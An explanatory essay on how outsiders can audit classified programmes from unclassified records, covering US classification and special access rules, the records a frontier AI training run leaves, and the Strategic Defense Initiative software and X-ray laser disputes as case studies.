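# Auditing classified AI programmes from unclassified material

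## Secret programmes and the outsiders who review them

Governments run some weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence programmes in secret, and sometimes ask outsiders to judge them. One such request led to *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program*, by the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a private non-profit body. It reviewed Star Gate, an American intelligence programme on the supposed ability to describe distant places without using any known sense. The CIA's *Unclassified Star Gate, and Related Documents Available for Review by AIR Committee* (1995), a single page dated 1 June, lists the papers available to the review panel, all of them unclassified. They comprised 41 reports that two contractors had written without secret material, 35 more from which the Defense Intelligence Agency had removed the secret passages, 12 from a contractor scientist's files, and an uncounted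 number of openly published documents. Another nine might follow if somebody could find the originals and clear them.

A panel that cannot see a programme's secret papers can read everything it has and still not know whether the missing papers would change its mind. Auditors who received only the unclassified reports of a secret AI project would have the same problem. Its seriousness depends on the rules that made the papers secret and on what the panel has to decide.

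### Classification, clearance and special access

In the United States those rules come almost entirely from the president, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). Harper names nuclear weapons information, which a 1954 statute covers, as the main exception. The central text, Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets an authorised official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it falls into one of eight subject categories, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The categories include weapons systems,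 intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Records that an AI company makes for its own purposes will not ordinarily meet the first condition, but the records of a model it trains for the government can.

The order forbids officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. It does let them classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal something new. A panel working for the government could therefore, in principle, compile open reports and end up with a classified document.

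Most classification decisions are derivative, meaning that somebody reuses classified material or follows a written guide. In 2017 officials made about 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones. That is the last year with a government-wide count, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, because the agencies' figures were too poor to keep publishing. Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that polices the system, found fault with eight of the nine guides they examined, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). They also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little bearing on whether the content deserved secrecy. Four of the five agencies mainly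 used other agencies' secrets, so the figure may not carry over to a weapons programme.

ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memorandum of 5 October 2026 in which the Pentagon's deputy secretary blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems". Outsiders should therefore be cautious about judging a hidden passage's importance from its secrecy marking.

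Two main conditions govern who may read classified material. The first is a clearance, an official finding, after vetting, that a person is eligible. A clearance alone does not give access to any particular file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), the holder should also have a demonstrated need-to-know for the specific material. Under Obama's order, the executive branch decides whether the person requires the item for an authorised government function. This is awkward for an outside reviewer, because the branch under review decides how much of the file the review requires. Agencies may waive need-to-know for historians and for former presidents and senior officials, but not for scientific reviewers or auditors.

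A special access programme adds its own list of admitted people. Officials may create such a programme only where the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires a candidate to have a nomination from somebody already inside, a current clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a willingness to take random polygraph tests. The public may know that an "acknowledged" programme exists, but not its details. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is itself secret. The Secretary of Defense may also "waive" normal reporting on an unacknowledged programme, and then only the chair, the senior opposition member, the staff directors and one security manager of each relevant congressional committee ordinarily learn of it. The Congressional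 Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* describes the intelligence agencies' equivalent.

Such deep secrecy has made even basic oversight hard. In *Special Access Programs* (1988), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Defense Department could not determine how many such programmes it had. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) judged that the Pentagon had become more orderly in running these programmes since the A-12 naval aircraft, a multi-billion-dollar failure under special access. It added that it was impossible to say whether the programmes had also become more successful.

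### How a record becomes public

The simplest case is a record that was never classified, such as a contractor's report on background science. Even a classified report usually contains some unclassified text, because its writers must mark which portions are classified.

Officials can also sanitise a classified document by removing the sensitive passages and releasing the rest. If they black out the text, a reader can see where the gaps are and how large. For an unclassified version, somebody who knows the secret text writes a new one without the secret details, and it may read so smoothly that a reader can't tell where material is missing. Obama's order encourages this practice. Whenever practicable, officials should move a small amount of secret material into a classified addendum, or prepare a product that can circulate at a lower classification level or in the open.

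Full declassification is slower. When officials classify a document, they set a date for declassifying it, normally no more than 25 years ahead, with exceptions for human sources and key weapons designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes ways to speed this up. A citizen can ask the originating agency for a review and appeal if it refuses. A freedom-of-information request is less useful, because the law exempts properly classified material. Congress's intelligence committees can vote to disclose a document, after which the president has five days to object.

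All of this is slow. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records that seventeen interview transcripts from the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 remained classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. A panel that must judge a running programme within months will mostly depend on material the agency has already left unclassified, or chooses to sanitise or rewrite in time.

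### What an audit may ask

Auditors may assess whether a programme's goal is feasible, whether its claimed results are real, whether the work is well run, and whether it is safe. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may be well run but have an impossible goal, or produce a system that works as claimed but is dangerous.

A system is technically feasible if someone can build it and it would work as claimed. An outsider can partly judge this from published science, which is enough to rule out an engine that would have to create energy from nothing. But many proposals break no law of nature, and their feasibility depends on how well some component performs. The reviewer then needs the performance figures, which the programme may be keeping secret.

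To find out whether results are real, a reviewer needs all the tests, including failures, with the raw measurements and the scoring rules. Suppose a programme runs twenty tests and ten succeed. If reviewers may see all ten successes but only one failure, they will calculate a success rate of 91 per cent (ten out of eleven) when the true rate is 50 per cent. They cannot correct for the difference, however many documents they have, unless they know the release rates, which are the shares of successes and of failures that they may see.

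Reviewing how a programme is managed requires budgets, contracts, schedules and internal correspondence. Much of this should in principle be easier to release, because officials may not use secrecy to hide inefficiency, but a budget can also reveal the size and purpose of a secret project. Safety is harder still to review. A safety reviewer most wants evidence of accidents, near misses, known weaknesses and unintended abilities. Officials have a standing ground to withhold this evidence, because "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" is one of the eight categories of information they may classify.

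The terms of a review can limit what the reviewers examine. The American Institutes for Research examined Star Gate's research separately from its use in gathering intelligence, and the review's remit excluded another part of the programme, foreign assessment.

### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers without clearances can work from open material alone. They can publish all their reasoning, and any reader can check it against the same papers. They have no duty of secrecy to the agency and do not need its permission to start. Their weakness is that they cannot tell how the open papers differ from the rest, as the Star Gate list illustrates.

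An agency can instead let outside reviewers with security clearances read the classified record and publish an unclassified version of their findings. These reviewers have to guess much less, but the public can't see all the evidence behind their conclusions and has to guess at the rest. How far the public can trust the findings depends largely on who chose the reviewers, whether they saw everything they asked for, and whether officials who checked the text for secrets also softened it.

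The remaining arrangement relies on government auditors who report in secret to a legislature. The auditors have institutional backing, and the legislators who read their findings control the programme's money. Their access is still limited; Department of Defense rules, for instance, allow officials to admit eligible GAO staff to special access programmes for specific projects. The public also learns little unless the auditors issue a public summary as well, as GAO did in 1988.

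### How a frontier AI model is made, and what records remain

To build a frontier AI model, engineers first collect an enormous amount of text, code and images, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and split the rest into short units called tokens. They choose a design for the model, a network with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. They train small versions and use them to predict how a large one will behave.

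The next stage is the frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time. It may use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software measures the error, known as the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats an immense number of times. Chips fail during the run, so the software regularly saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which engineers can resume from or go back to.

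At this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers. They also give it tasks, have a person, a program or another model grade its attempts, and adjust the weights to make highly graded behaviour more frequent. Staff run evaluations during and after this training to test what the model can do, whether it could help somebody cause serious harm, and how it behaves when a task gives it an opportunity to cheat.

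| Stage | Records it leaves | Audit questions they bear on most |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lists of sources, filtering code, samples of discarded material | Is the work well run? Is it safe? |
| Training run | Settings, loss over time, logs of chip use and faults, checkpoints | Are the results real? Is the work well run? |
| Later training | Tasks, grading rules, transcripts of the model's attempts | Is it safe? |
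| Evaluation | Test questions, full outputs, scores, tests left out of the summary | Are the results real? Is it safe? |

The table omits feasibility because once a model is finished, its existence largely shows that it could be built. Feasibility matters again when the request is for money to build a system more capable than any yet trained.

An auditor with a checkpoint can run the AI model again on questions they choose, and can compare an early copy with a late one to find when a behaviour appeared. Reviewers of older programmes lacked this option. A missile test, for example, happens once, and anyone who judges it later depends on what the instruments recorded. But whoever copies the final checkpoint has, in effect, the model itself, so a security officer has strong reasons to keep it from visitors. The evaluation summary is much easier to release, but the project's own staff choose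 which tests to run and which results to report.

### Four positions on outside review

Some people hold that open material is enough to judge feasibility, because physical and mathematical limits do not depend on secret information. Others reply that withheld test data can decide the question, and that reviewers without it may be confidently wrong. A third group wants reviewers with security clearance to read the secret record and publish an unclassified report on it. Others would keep oversight inside government, trusting official auditors and legislators to examine the secrets and accepting that the public will see little of what they find.

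## The case that open material is enough to judge feasibility

An outsider can sometimes judge a secret programme infeasible without seeing any classified material. This is possible when the programme's announced goal depends on a requirement that well-established principles show nobody can meet. A secret result could rescue the programme only by overturning those principles or by showing that the goal does not need the requirement.

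The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to a real military programme concerned software, which no law of physics ruled out. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, was meant to do this with a network of sensors and weapons, many in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had succeeded. In 1985 the SDI office asked a panel of computer scientists how to build such a system. One of them, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June and sent in eight short essays explaining why nobody could ever trust the software.

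### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In an amplifier, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers who test it at several points can trust its behaviour in between. In software, one changed digit can send the program down a different path, so a successful test may reveal little about neighbouring cases. Testers also cannot try every case. A program that depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations of them, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

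Programmers rely on trial and error. They write a program, test it, correct it, and release it once new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to accept. Users then find more errors. Parnas argued that missile defence would deprive programmers of this process.

First, the programmers would not know what they were defending against. Anyone writing software to aim weapons must make assumptions about the targets, for instance to decide how often to read a sensor and which signals to discard as noise. Soviet engineers would choose how the warheads and decoys behaved, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. They could also attack the defence itself, so the programmers could not predict which computers and communication links would still work. Engineers can build systems that survive partial failure, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where failures were rare,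 independent of one another and familiar from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

Nobody could test the system realistically before its first use, because that would take a nuclear attack. Parnas contrasted this with military aircraft, where even a minor software change leads to ground tests and then to flights that closely resemble battle. Errors still appear in combat, and crews correct them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile attack might last half an hour, which leaves no time for such repairs.

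The computers would also have to meet strict deadlines under a load that nobody could predict. The software would be much larger than any yet attempted, and separate teams would keep changing its parts. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

### Why he expected no help from new methods

SDI was a research programme, so its managers could reply that research would find a way to make the software reliable. One of them, Commander James Offutt, a deputy director in the SDI office, told the *New York Times* it was "probably true" that current techniques would not produce reliable programs, but said the office had asked the panel to look for other techniques (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

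Parnas had already considered the candidate methods. He had spent years at the Naval Research Laboratory rebuilding one of the Navy's programs with the most careful methods that academics recommended. The laboratory expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going eight years after the decision to start. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. They also worked best when the designers had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

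Much artificial intelligence at the time consisted of rules of thumb that programmers had collected from human experts. Parnas found such rules incomplete and inconsistent. Programmers added a new one whenever the old ones failed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. For missile defence, he doubted there were any experts to ask, since perhaps nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

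Other researchers hoped to generate programs automatically from a description of what they should do, or to prove mathematically that a program matched its description. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, a tiny fraction of what SDI would need. His deeper objection was that both methods start from a correct description, and part of the description for SDI depended on what the enemy would do. Even a flawless proof would show only that the program matched its description, which might be wrong. This objection has held up better than the one about size, because better tools can handle longer programs but cannot supply facts that an opponent has yet to decide.

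### What Parnas relied on

Parnas cited no classified finding about SDI, although Mohr and the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* both report that he was cleared for military secrets. He based his conclusions on more than 20 years of research in software engineering, including more than eight on software for military aircraft, and on his familiarity with working military programs. He told Mohr that he had made up his mind after the panel's first meeting and some thought about the problem.

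The panel Parnas left also worked from open material. According to its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), everything the full panel discussed was unclassified. Readers could not inspect all the military software Parnas's experience was based on, but they could follow the main steps of his argument without it.

The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library nevertheless withheld his essays as classified. A withdrawal sheet in *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985), a folder of White House papers at the library, lists the resignation letter and all eight essays under the exemption for classified information. The library released them in June 2007, more than two decades after *American Scientist* had printed the essays in full.

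### A different design

The Eastport Study Group, chaired by Danny Cohen, was more hopeful. It judged that SDI's software was feasible with technology that engineers could develop within several years.

Its members nevertheless accepted much of Parnas's diagnosis. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with them in August, reported on an internet discussion list, Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), that they agreed present techniques could not produce the software outlined in an earlier government study. They did not think that adding artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof would be enough either. They wanted to change the system so that its software would be easier to produce.

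Contractors had been designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software that coordinated them as a late addition, accounting for less than 5 per cent of the cost. The study group preferred to have groups of orbiting stations act largely on local information. Two stations might sometimes fire at the same missile, but the group calculated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Accepting that loss would let engineers test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform.

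The group compared this with how planners judge offensive missiles. Nobody has ever fired a whole arsenal, but if one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion to hit in war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

The inference depends on failures being independent. If 1,000 defensive stations each have an 80 per cent chance of working and fail independently, about 800 will work, and the number will almost never fall below 760. But if they all run the same program and the enemy uses a decoy that the programmers did not foresee, all 1,000 may fail together. Tests on single stations would reveal this danger only if the testers thought of that decoy.

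Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. He argued that spare equipment protects against separate breakdowns but not against a design fault, which every copy shares. The study group also proposed running large simulations and feeding imaginary attacks into the system once it was in orbit. These tests would catch many errors, though whoever writes a simulation must guess at the enemy's tactics just as the programmers do. The decentralised design therefore did more to address Parnas's worries about size and coordination than his worry about an unknown attack.

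### The telephone network and other replies

John McCarthy (1985), a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in a letter of 31 July that the critics had "no basis in computer science" for predicting failure. His main example was the program that ran AT&T's telephone switches. It had 50 million lines, compared with an official estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI, and it worked as soon as AT&T turned it on.

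At the Senate hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice-president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, also used the telephone network as an example, pointing out that it was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas answered that people had used the network heavily for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) later compared six kinds of computer system by six properties that make design and testing harder, such as an adversary who tries to fool the system and controls the starting conditions. Telephone switching had few of these properties, a fighter jet had most, and only missile defence had all six.

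Martin Moore, a software analyst, offered a better counterexample on the discussion list. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. Nobody could test it fully without destroying a rocket, but he judged the risk of failure acceptably low. People can reasonably trust some software that they have never fully tested. But this system did not face an opponent trying to deceive it. Parnas's argument is much stronger when software cannot be tested realistically and also faces an opponent who adapts.

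McCarthy also wrote that no accepted principle of computer science could show that a mathematically possible program was impossible to write and debug. Parnas replied that he had claimed something weaker. He accepted that programmers might happen to write a working program, but argued that they could not know with confidence that it met its specification, or that the specification was right.

### A dispute about premises

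Much of the disagreement was about how trustworthy the defence had to be, and for what purpose. Parnas wanted strong grounds for believing, before the first battle, that the system would not fail catastrophically. He took this standard from Reagan's goal. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a defence nobody trusted would not allow the United States to give up nuclear deterrence. The Eastport Study Group did not expect the early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure of success. Horning was surprised that the panel treated reliability as something it could lower to make the problem easier.

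In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Adams traced some of the confusion to two readings of Reagan's speech. Parnas held that only eliminating nuclear arsenals would make the weapons obsolete, while Cohen counted any progress towards a missile defence as an achievement. Much depends on which reading is used. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 99.9 per cent would let ten through, and one that stopped 90 per cent would let through a thousand. The second would fail to protect the population, though it might still deter an attack.

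When the software engineer Frederick Brooks asked how good was good enough, Parnas answered that "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is". That follows if Americans are to rely on the defence to survive. It is less clear if the purpose is to create doubt among Soviet planners, who might hesitate to attack even a defence that its own builders could not vouch for.

The two sides also assumed different designs, or none. In his working notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy called the computer requirements "completely unknown" because physicists had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons. In a later draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that nobody could fully estimate whether the software was practicable until there was a definite proposal. Richard Lipton, a member of the panel, asked how critics could call its proposal impossible when the panel did not yet know what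 it would propose. Parnas started from similar ignorance and concluded that the task was hopeless. Although the choice of weapons would become clear as the programme went on, the enemy's tactics might stay unknown until the attack.

Neither McCarthy's letter nor the Eastport report relied on a secret result. Secret American intelligence on Soviet warheads and decoys could have mattered, since it would have narrowed the range of attacks that programmers had to plan for. But it could not have settled whether the system was feasible, because Soviet engineers could change their designs later.

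Bowyer sums up the two positions as "We can't test it" and "We can build it", and thinks that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and went unanswered. Adams quotes a similar judgement from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. Parnas does seem to have had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether anyone could be confident in the system before its first use. Whether an imperfect defence was worth building was a separate question. Experience never settled either one, because SDI was never built, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. Both sides had enough open material to argue their case, but they did not reach agreement.

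### When a verdict from open material holds

Outsiders can judge a programme's feasibility from open material only if its goal is public and stays fixed. SDI's goal was public, but it changed. The original goal was to make nuclear weapons obsolete. In January 1985 a White House pamphlet described a far more modest purpose, finding technologies that might strengthen deterrence. A proof that the original goal was out of reach would not have shown that the revised programme must fail. If a programme's purpose is itself secret, as it may be under special access, outsiders cannot judge whether it is feasible.

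The requirement must also follow from the goal, whatever design the engineers choose. Parnas's objections differ in this respect.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown targets and decoys | An enemy who can adapt | Intelligence, in part |
| No realistic test | The mission | Simulation, in part |
| No time for repairs | The short flight of a missile | Practice with simulated attacks, in part |
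| Size and tight coordination | The contractors' designs | A looser design |
| Proofs only of short programs | The state of research in 1985 | Better methods |

Any designer who accepted Reagan's goal would face the obstacles in the first three rows. Together they make a strong case without the other two rows, so Parnas's argument still partly holds against the Eastport Study Group's redesign.

Finally, secret research must be unlikely to have changed the limit. It is very unlikely to have overturned a law of physics or a mathematical theorem, and it cannot take away an enemy's freedom to change tactics. But it may well have improved on the best published technique. Parnas mentions a 1940s paper on automatic programming that was classified for a while. In 1985 there was at least some evidence against a secret breakthrough in software, because Offutt, who would probably have known of one,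 conceded that current techniques were inadequate. Outsiders had much less evidence about some of the weapons, such as the X-ray laser, whose test results were secret.

### Why "this cannot work" is easier to show than "this will work"

A complicated system fails if any essential part fails. If it has ten such parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 35 per cent. A critic needs to show only that one part is impossible, and may be able to do so from published science. A supporter has to show that all ten will work, including any whose performance is secret, and cannot rule out that a classified test has already exposed a fatal flaw.

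The Eastport Study Group's favourable finding was cautious. It concerned technology that engineers had yet to develop, and it depended on their choosing a suitable design. In July, one of the group's members, Charles Seitz, had told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not convinced either way.

Open material can support a confident judgement that a programme is feasible when somebody has already done the same thing in public. McCarthy wanted to use the telephone network as such a precedent, but it differed from missile defence in the respects that worried Parnas.

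### Feasibility and AI

Outsiders can often judge more easily that a secret AI project could succeed than that it cannot. If a company sells a model with a certain ability, a government with similar chips, data and staff can probably build one too.

Analysts using only open material can work out some physical limits. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If a project claims to have completed a larger training run on those chips in that time, the claim is false, and classified evidence could not change that. But this calculation does not limit what the finished model can do, because the project may have a secret training method that gets more ability out of the same number of operations.

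The goal is often vague as well. "The most capable model in the world" is not a fixed requirement, because it depends on what rival companies build. To judge feasibility, a critic would first need a definite claim, such as that the model will perform a particular task at a stated error rate.

Limits on what AI can do have also moved quickly. In 1985 Parnas, looking about 20 years ahead, thought that people greatly exaggerated what automatic programming could do, and he expected little from mathematical proof. By late 2026 AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often from instructions in ordinary language, and they have proved famous open conjectures in a form that a computer can check. A reviewer who had rejected a secret software project only because no tool could write or verify so much code would have to withdraw that verdict. The leading AI companies also have stronger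 models than the ones they have released, so published results show only the minimum that AI can do, and outsiders cannot tell how far ahead the unpublished work is.

Parnas's point about confidence applies to AI better than any estimate of what models will be unable to do. If the managers of a classified project claimed that their tests had proved a model safe against every future attempt to misuse it, an outsider could reject that claim without seeing the test results, even though the model might be safe. Attackers can choose their methods after the tests are over, and a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all.

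## The case that withheld test data can decide the question

Parnas could argue without test results because his main premises, that the enemy would adapt and that no realistic test was possible, were public. Other parts of the Strategic Defense Initiative raised questions that depended on measurements, such as how much of a laser's power reaches a missile and whether that is enough to destroy it. If the measurements are secret, an outsider cannot check a promoter's claim of success or a critic's claim of failure. Published physics may not help, since it may be compatible with both.

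One well-documented dispute of this kind was about the X-ray laser that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, tried to develop in the 1980s.

### A laser powered by a bomb

In a laser, a burst of energy excites the atoms of some material, and light passing through makes them give off more light of the same colour in the same direction. An X-ray laser needs a great deal of energy in an extremely short time, which a nuclear explosion can supply. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes a weapon design that *Aviation Week* reported from a leak in 1981. About 50 thin rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long, would surround a single bomb in space, each pointing at a different missile. When the bomb went off, each rod would send out a narrow beam of X-rays before the explosion destroyed the rod.

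No law of physics ruled this out. The main uncertainty was the brightness of the beams, which GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) defines as the power delivered per unit of solid angle. A laser becomes brighter if it emits more power or concentrates the same power into a narrower cone. Dividing the brightness by the square of the distance gives the power falling on each square metre of the target, so a laser must be four times as bright to do the same damage at twice the distance.

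A measurement error could therefore make a useless weapon look promising. If engineers believe that a laser can destroy a missile 3,000 kilometres away, but their instrument read ten times too high, the true range is 3,000 kilometres divided by the square root of ten, or about 950 kilometres.

To judge the weapon, an outsider needed to know both the brightness achieved and the brightness required. In 1985 two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Bill Green, asked what intensity each military use would need. The Department of Energy, which ran the programme, said publicly only that the requirements differed between missions, according to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986). The department said that one purpose of the research was to find out what intensity the laser could reach.

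### How an instrument could mislead

Livermore tested the laser by exploding nuclear devices under the Nevada desert. Scientists used one instrument to measure the beam's colour, another to measure its spread, and a third to record both its total power and when it started and stopped.

The tests were expensive, and two of the first four that Hecht describes produced no usable result. An equipment failure spoiled the first, in September 1978, and the sensors failed in the third, in March 1983. The tests in November 1980 and December 1983 succeeded.

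A working instrument could still give a wrong reading. Livermore's scientists judged the beam's power partly from the light given off by beryllium reflectors in its path. But the reflectors also glowed when the explosion heated them, and oxygen in them added to the glow. Unless the scientists measured this extra light separately and subtracted it, the laser would seem brighter than it was. The Department of Energy acknowledged a problem of this general kind, telling Congress that the laser pulse "interacts strongly with the measuring device".

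In the autumn of 1985 *Science* magazine reported that Livermore's researchers had judged a recent test a success, then found that they had calibrated their equipment wrongly. The laboratory would not say whether this was accurate, because much of the work was secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*. On 12 November the newspaper's reporter Robert Scheer wrote that scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had found a serious design flaw in the device that measured the beam's intensity. An internal review at Livermore agreed, as the newspaper's *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* recounts. Livermore was nevertheless going ahead with another test, costing $30 million, instead of waiting six months to a year for a better instrument.

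### What Teller and Wood told officials

Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore and led the development of the hydrogen bomb, was the laser's most influential supporter. On 22 December 1983, six days after the successful test, he wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

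Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for the programme, thought this premature. He drafted a letter that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and said that many questions of physics were still open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that the letter not be sent, and Woodruff did not send it. Batzel thought that Keyworth, himself a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread Teller's claims.

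GAO found that the scientists had no agreed figure, such as 80 per cent agreement, that separated "quantitative" from "qualitative", so the secret data alone may not settle which phrase was right. Woodruff's position was also closer to Teller's than his draft suggested. In a memorandum to Keyworth and others three weeks later, he wrote that two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions and kept the weaker phrase for the third. He added that nobody could yet determine whether a weapon was feasible.

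A year later Teller made much larger claims. He wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and to Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a new idea for a laser far brighter than the original design, Excalibur. Teller told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose within its view. Livermore had begun experiments on possible components but had not yet done a nuclear test of the idea.

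Woodruff drafted a reply to this letter too. He wrote that it was "not impossible, but very unlikely" that Livermore would ever build something close to what Teller described. He added that even the original brightness goal was out of reach that century without more money, and that a complete weapon would take several billion dollars beyond that. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the reply, partly because he did not want a laboratory manager asking an arms negotiator for funds. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for about two hours, but left no written account of his objections.

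In April 1985 Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist who worked closely with Teller, briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood told Casey how many separate beams the laser could aim and listed five achievements of the nuclear tests. Woodruff disputed the number of beams and two of the five achievements, which concerned the laser's energy and efficiency. He resigned his post that October. At the time he denied any connection with the report in *Science*, and the public did not learn of his complaint against Teller and Wood for another two years.

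### GAO's review of the instruments

After Scheer's article, Markey, Green and 28 other members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, code-named Goldstone (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*). The Pentagon refused, saying Goldstone itself would address the technical problems (Los Angeles Times, *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*). Livermore carried out the test on 28 December 1985.

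Markey and Green also asked GAO to investigate. Its staff read programme documents and interviewed managers, scientists and reviewers at the laboratories. They gave the two congressmen a classified briefing in April 1986 and published an unclassified report in June.

GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that the instruments had no "design flaw". But it also reported that Livermore's own analysis had raised questions about the accuracy of some data, that the laboratory had rearranged some equipment as a result, and that calculations of the beam's absolute power in past tests had been inaccurate. GAO wrote that it "cannot explain the basis for our conclusion in this unclassified document", so a reader of the public report cannot tell whether GAO and the newspaper's sources disagreed about the instruments or only about what counts as a flaw.

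On the question that mattered most to Congress, GAO also gave its detailed answer only in the classified briefing. Markey and Green had asked whether a more accurate instrument would have taken another six months, and whether Livermore could have delayed the test until it was ready. The public report says there was no need for a delay. It does not give Goldstone's result, although the test had taken place five months earlier.

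GAO did add information that outsiders could not have obtained themselves. It interviewed every reviewer and critic named in Scheer's article and reported that none doubted that the device had produced laser light. They generally supported the programme but had identified problems that it needed to solve. GAO also established that Livermore had presented results to the Strategic Defense Initiative office in June 1985 and returned in July with corrected figures. It offered no opinion on the department's assurance that the laboratory had always conveyed the programme's status accurately, because its review had been too limited.

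### GAO's review of the claims

Woodruff filed a formal grievance in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran Livermore. He accused Teller and Wood of giving policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements. An unknown person sent a copy to a group of scientists, many of whom opposed missile defence, and they passed it to the press. When a reporter asked what the incorrect information was, Woodruff replied that the public would never know, because it was "legitimately classified" (Los Angeles Times, *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, 1987). Five days after that story appeared, Representative George Brown asked GAO to look into the dispute.

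By agreement with Brown's office, GAO compared Teller and Wood's statements with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told officials about the same subjects. It accepted the managers' information as the standard without verifying it, and did not try to find out whether Teller and Wood were right. GAO briefed Brown in secret in February 1988 and released a public version in July, with brackets wherever general wording replaced a classified detail.

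GAO's main finding was that the managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. Their estimates of when Livermore could reach the first brightness goal generally supported Teller's, and Woodruff's deputy had described the number of beams in much the same words as Wood. GAO also asked scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement.

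This supported Teller less than it may appear. If the managers were also too optimistic, the comparison would show only that two exaggerated accounts agreed. The managers' presentations did not include the Super-Excalibur goal until shortly after Teller's letters, so the managers may not have been independent of him on that subject. Woodruff wrote, however, that the laboratory had been discussing the idea for some time. GAO found no manager who had given a date for reaching the goal, whereas Teller had told McFarlane that it might be possible within a few years, given moderate support and considerable luck. GAO did not check the laboratory's records for anything like the claim about the executive desk, the most dramatic of all. Batzel had told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim, and he told GAO that none refuted it either.

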